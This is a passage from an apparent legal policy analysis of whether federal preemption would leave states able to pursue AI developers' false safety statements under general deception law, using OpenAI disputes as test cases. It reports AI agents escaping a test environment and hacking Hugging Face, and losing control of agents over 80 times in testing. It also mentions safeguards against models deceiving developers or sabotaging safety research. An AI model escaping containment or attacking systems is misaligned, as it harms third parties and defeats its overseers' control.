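The 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed lapses then. Republicans could still try to attach preemption to must-pass legislation in December, as supporters of the moratorium tried with the defence bill in 2025. Otherwise, the sponsors would have to introduce a new bill in the next Congress. Section 9 would then matter mostly as a model for later drafters, and a court interpreting a 2027 statute would have less reason to rely on the July summary, which names SB 53 and RAISE. If Congress adopted Trahan's floor,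 the change from the July wording would be evidence that it meant to let stronger state laws stand.

Democrats gained full control of six more state governments in November, and Lau and colleagues think states may move faster than the federal government. If several states copied the ban on false safety statements, developers would have more reason to seek federal preemption, and more attorneys general would have a reason to oppose it.

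## Bringing the same case under general deception law

If Congress preempted the false-statement bans but left general deception law in place, an attorney general who believed a developer had lied about safety would have to sue under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) or New York's General Business Law. A watchdog group's accusation against OpenAI in February 2026 is a useful test case because it concerns a published framework and a real safety report.

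### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, which ranks dangerous capabilities and lists the safeguards each level requires. OpenAI said it did this as a precaution and had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level.

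The Midas Project, which tracks AI companies' safety commitments, claimed that the High rating also called for safeguards against misalignment, in which a model works against its developer by, for example, deceiving it or sabotaging safety research. The group said OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before release (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

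OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it required the extra safeguards only when a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Its tests had not found that ability in the model, and its internal experts agreed. But OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI advocacy group, wrote that the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

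No court or agency has confirmed the allegation. The California attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation. Fortune (2026) covered the dispute again in July, when experts questioned whether OpenAI had properly applied its misalignment safeguards to models used inside the company.

The Midas Project's main claim is that OpenAI broke its framework. If the framework did call for the safeguards, releasing the model without them violated SB 53 even if OpenAI had said nothing about it. A claim under the false-statement ban requires a statement. The most likely one is in the introduction to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, which describes the company as treating the model as High and "activating the associated safeguards". Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*,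 an article on the Midas Project's findings, contrasts this with page 29 of the same report, where OpenAI acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

OpenAI has a good defense to the false-statement claim. Two sentences after the disputed phrase, the introduction describes the cybersecurity safeguards as "designed to impede and disrupt threat actors", which suggests that it meant protection against human hackers, not against a misaligned model. The report also explained how OpenAI interpreted its framework, so a careful reader could tell which safeguards the company had considered unnecessary. The spokesperson's later statement to Nolan that the model had "completed our full testing and governance process" may be easier to challenge. That statement was arguably false if the framework did require the missing safeguards. Still, the false-statement claim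 is weaker than the claim that OpenAI broke its framework.

### California's enforcement so far

As of 3 December 2026, California does not appear to have sued anyone for civil penalties under SB 53. The Midas Project has made further accusations about a second OpenAI document, the Frontier Governance Framework, published in May. In it, OpenAI committed to rating each new model from one to three in four risk categories, including loss of control. According to Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI* (2026), a Romanian report relaying Fortune's coverage, the group could find no such ratings for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI replied that it complied with the law and had evaluated the models under its Preparedness Framework. Like the earlier accusations, these allege that OpenAI failed to follow its framework, not that it lied about it.

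California's first major case over frontier safety relies on general law. On 16 November 2026 Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the July attack in which its agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI told customers and the public that it monitored its models and tested them in secure environments, when in fact it "failed to comply with its own internal policies". This alleged conduct is close to what SB 53's framework limb forbids, but the caption cites only the UCL and the state's public nuisance statute. SB 53 could still play a role, because a UCL claim can borrow other laws.

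Bonta may have had good reasons to choose general law while the ban was in force. SB 53 offers only a civil penalty, while the UCL also lets a judge order a company to change its conduct. The attack also took place during testing, and SB 53 may not clearly cover monitoring at that stage. In August, OpenAI had asked California to add explicit duties to monitor models during training and evaluation, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* (2026).

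OpenAI said the suit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the claims. Other states had already sued the company under general law. Florida's attorney general accused it of concealing ChatGPT's risks in what his office called the first state-led lawsuit of its kind (*Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). Eight more states sued in October over harm to users, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*.

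### Pleading the false statement twice

Suppose California sued over the phrase "activating the associated safeguards" under both SB 53 and the UCL. Under SB 53, the attorney general would have to prove that OpenAI was a large frontier developer and that the Preparedness Framework was its "frontier AI framework." In the reply that Nolan reported, OpenAI argued about what the document meant and did not deny that it was the right document, but another developer might deny that. Gallagher reports that Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53 and kept its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary commitment. A false claim about following the voluntary policy might fall outside the framework limb, although the risk limb could still cover it as a statement about managing catastrophic risk.

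A UCL claim does not depend on how much computing power the company used, how much it earned or which of its documents the statute recognises. The state would have to show that the statement was part of the company's business and likely to deceive the people it was aimed at. For a coding model, those people are mostly software developers and the firms that employ them. A firm deciding whether to let an AI agent change its code might well take "the associated safeguards" to include protection against an agent that misbehaves. The state could support that reading with a survey or customers' testimony, and would not have to find a customer who had relied on the phrase.

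The explanation later in the report would help OpenAI under both laws, but it might not be enough. In *Williams v. Gerber Products* (2008), the Ninth Circuit held that shoppers need not read the small print on the side of a snack package to correct a misleading impression from the front. But a judge might expect a professional buyer comparing AI models to read a safety report more closely than a hurried shopper reads a package.

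OpenAI's claim that the framework was ambiguous would also work differently under the two laws. Under SB 53, the company would use it to invoke the good-faith exemption, arguing that its reading of its own policy was honest and reasonable and that it had disclosed that reading. The UCL has no such exemption, so an honest misreading would not excuse a misleading claim. But the state would need to prove that customers understood the claim the way the Midas Project did, and few of them are likely to have studied the Preparedness Framework.

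### Why the "unlawful" branch would fail

The UCL treats "unlawful" and "fraudulent" practices as separate wrongs, and an attorney general can plead either or both. While SB 53 is in force, a claim under the "unlawful" branch could borrow both its ban on false statements and its duty to comply with a framework. If federal law displaced those provisions, the state could no longer borrow them. SB 53's clause yielding to federal law leads to the same result.

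California might instead try to use the UCL to enforce a federal duty. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), the California Supreme Court let customers sue under the UCL over violations of the federal Truth in Savings Act, although Congress had repealed their right to sue under that act. If Congress enacted the FRONTIER Act's rule against knowing falsehoods in transparency reports, the state could make a similar argument. A developer would object that a UCL suit would bypass the bill's requirements that states opt in and notify the US attorney general. That objection is strong because the Truth in Savings Act expressly left room for consistent state laws.

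The "fraudulent" branch of the UCL prohibits deceptive practices directly, so a claim under it does not need another statute. The attorney general would do best to leave SB 53's definitions out of the complaint and accuse the company of misleading its customers. Evidence that the company departed from its framework would still help prove that the statement was false, but the departure alone would not be enough for a claim. If a developer quietly broke its framework and never said or implied that it was following it, the state would have no claim under this branch.

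The "unfair" branch might cover some of that conduct, and Bonta's suit relies on it too. But that branch raises a harder preemption question because the state would be challenging how a company builds and tests models, not what it says about them. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the November suit would force OpenAI to adopt monitoring systems and secure testing environments. If a federal law barred states from regulating AI development, a developer would compare such an order to the airline guidelines in *Morales*, where attorneys general had used general statutes to set rules for one industry. An exception for generally applicable law would help the state respond, but a penalty for a false statement would be easier to defend.

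### How courts count violations

SB 53 allows a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The UCL allows up to $2,500, so the state would need 400 UCL violations to match one maximum SB 53 penalty. Bonta's complaint asks for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). With two named defendants, 200 violations would be enough if both were liable for all of them. A court can add a penalty of up to $2,500 under the False Advertising Law when the same claim violates both that law and the UCL.

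| Law | Maximum per violation | Violations needed for $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million | 1 |
| UCL | $2,500 | 400 |
| UCL and False Advertising Law together | $5,000 | 200 |
| RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million | 1 |
| New York's sections 349 and 350 | $5,000 | 200 |

The comparison depends on what counts as a violation, which the UCL does not define. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), the state sued the company and its subsidiary Ethicon for misleading doctors and patients about the dangers of pelvic mesh, a surgical implant. The trial judge counted individual communications, including the instructions packed with each device, instead of treating the marketing campaign as one violation. He found 153,351 violations of the UCL and 121,844 of the False Advertising Law. At $1,250 each, half the maximum, the penalties totaled almost $344 million.

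A California appeals court accepted most of that method but removed about $42 million because the trial judge had counted conversations between sales representatives and doctors without evidence of what the representatives had said. The remaining penalty of about $302 million was more than 300 times SB 53's maximum for one violation.

Violations are harder to count for an AI safety report than for boxes of leaflets, because a company usually posts one copy on its website. In *People v. Superior Court (Olson)* (1979), an earlier California case about newspaper advertising, the court held that one publication is at least one violation, with further violations for people who read the advertisement or responded to it. Suppose a developer falsely reports that it has installed a safeguard, and 3,000 businesses then read the report and buy access to the model. The maximum UCL penalty would be $7.5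 million if the judge counted each business, but $2,500 if the judge counted only the publication. Under SB 53, the state could ask for up to $1 million without proving how many people had read the report.

Judges must also consider how serious and persistent the misconduct was, whether it was wilful, and how much money the defendant has, so a high count of violations does not guarantee a high penalty. But penalties under the UCL can grow in proportion to a large company's sales, while those under SB 53 may not. Gallagher considers $1 million too little to deter OpenAI, given its valuation of $730 billion at the time.

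In New York, the attorney general can seek up to $5,000 for each violation of section 349 or 350. It would take 200 such violations to match the RAISE Act's $1 million maximum for a first violation, and 600 to match its $3 million maximum for a later one.

### Reports that federal law requires

If Congress required developers to report to a federal agency, a state's suit over those reports could fail even under general deception law. The main authority is again *Buckman*. Thousands of patients said screws implanted in their spines had injured them. They sued a consulting company that had helped the manufacturer get federal clearance, alleging that the consultant had lied to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about the screws' intended use and that the FDA would not have cleared them otherwise.

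The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claims. Chief Justice Rehnquist reasoned that the relationship between a federal agency and the companies it regulates is federal from beginning to end, and that the FDA needed freedom to choose how to respond to fraud. He added that state lawsuits might lead applicants to send the agency many unnecessary documents for fear that a jury would later find something missing. The Court found the claims impliedly preempted and held that the medical device law's express preemption clause did not prevent this. An exception for generally applicable state law might therefore not protect a similar claim unless Congress worded it to cover implied preemption too.

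Under the FRONTIER Act, large developers would send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of the risks from internal use. If a company lied in one, *Buckman* would probably block a state suit for deceiving the department. A mandatory public transparency report would be different, because customers would read it as well as officials. The state could argue that the company had deceived its customers, who would have had a claim even if no federal law had required the report. In *Buckman*, Rehnquist distinguished claims of that kind from the patients' case against the consultant, which existed only because of the federal disclosure requirements.

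A state's case would be weaker if it rested on an omission. For example, a developer might leave a failed test out of its federal transparency report. If the attorney general argued that the federal act required the company to include the test, the claim would depend on federal law and be more like the one in *Buckman*. The claim would rest on ordinary deception law if the argument were instead that the omission made the company's sales claims misleading.

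Federal appeals courts disagree about borderline cases. Michigan shields drug makers from many lawsuits if the FDA approved the drug, unless the company obtained approval by fraud. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, held in *Desiano v. Warner-Lambert* (2006) that *Buckman* did not stop patients from proving such fraud. The patients were suing over ordinary injuries and needed to prove fraud only to defeat a defence. The Sixth Circuit's earlier ruling in *Garcia v. Wyeth-Ayerst Laboratories* (2004) was less favourable to patients. The Supreme Court divided four to four when it reviewed *Desiano* in 2008, which left both rulings in place.

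### What the states would lose

General deception law would do little about lies that customers never see, such as a false summary sent to California's Office of Emergency Services or false testimony to legislators. New York has a partial substitute. Section 63(12) of its Executive Law lets the attorney general sue over repeated or persistent fraud in the conduct of a business, whether or not the victims are consumers. The state used it against Donald Trump's company over financial statements given to banks and insurers. It might also cover a developer that sent a false summary every quarter, although courts have not decided whether it applies to misstatements about catastrophic risk made to a state office. Section 63(12) sets no fixed penalty. The state can ask for an injunction, compensation or the return of profits, and a lie that cost nobody money might lead only to an injunction.

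Evidence would be harder to obtain if a federal law displaced the rest of SB 53 along with the ban. The act gives the state reports of serious incidents, regular summaries of internal risk and a written framework to compare with a company's conduct. Without these, investigators would depend more on subpoenas. In its November complaint, the state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. The state also says OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, so the investigation did produce new information. The company says it has worked constructively with the office.

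Employees would also lose some protection if SB 53 were preempted. California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects workers who reasonably believe they are reporting a violation of the law. While SB 53 is in force, an engineer who reports that a company ignored its safety framework can cite SB 53 as the law the company broke. Without it, the engineer would need a reason to think the company had broken another law, for instance by falsely telling customers that it was following the framework.
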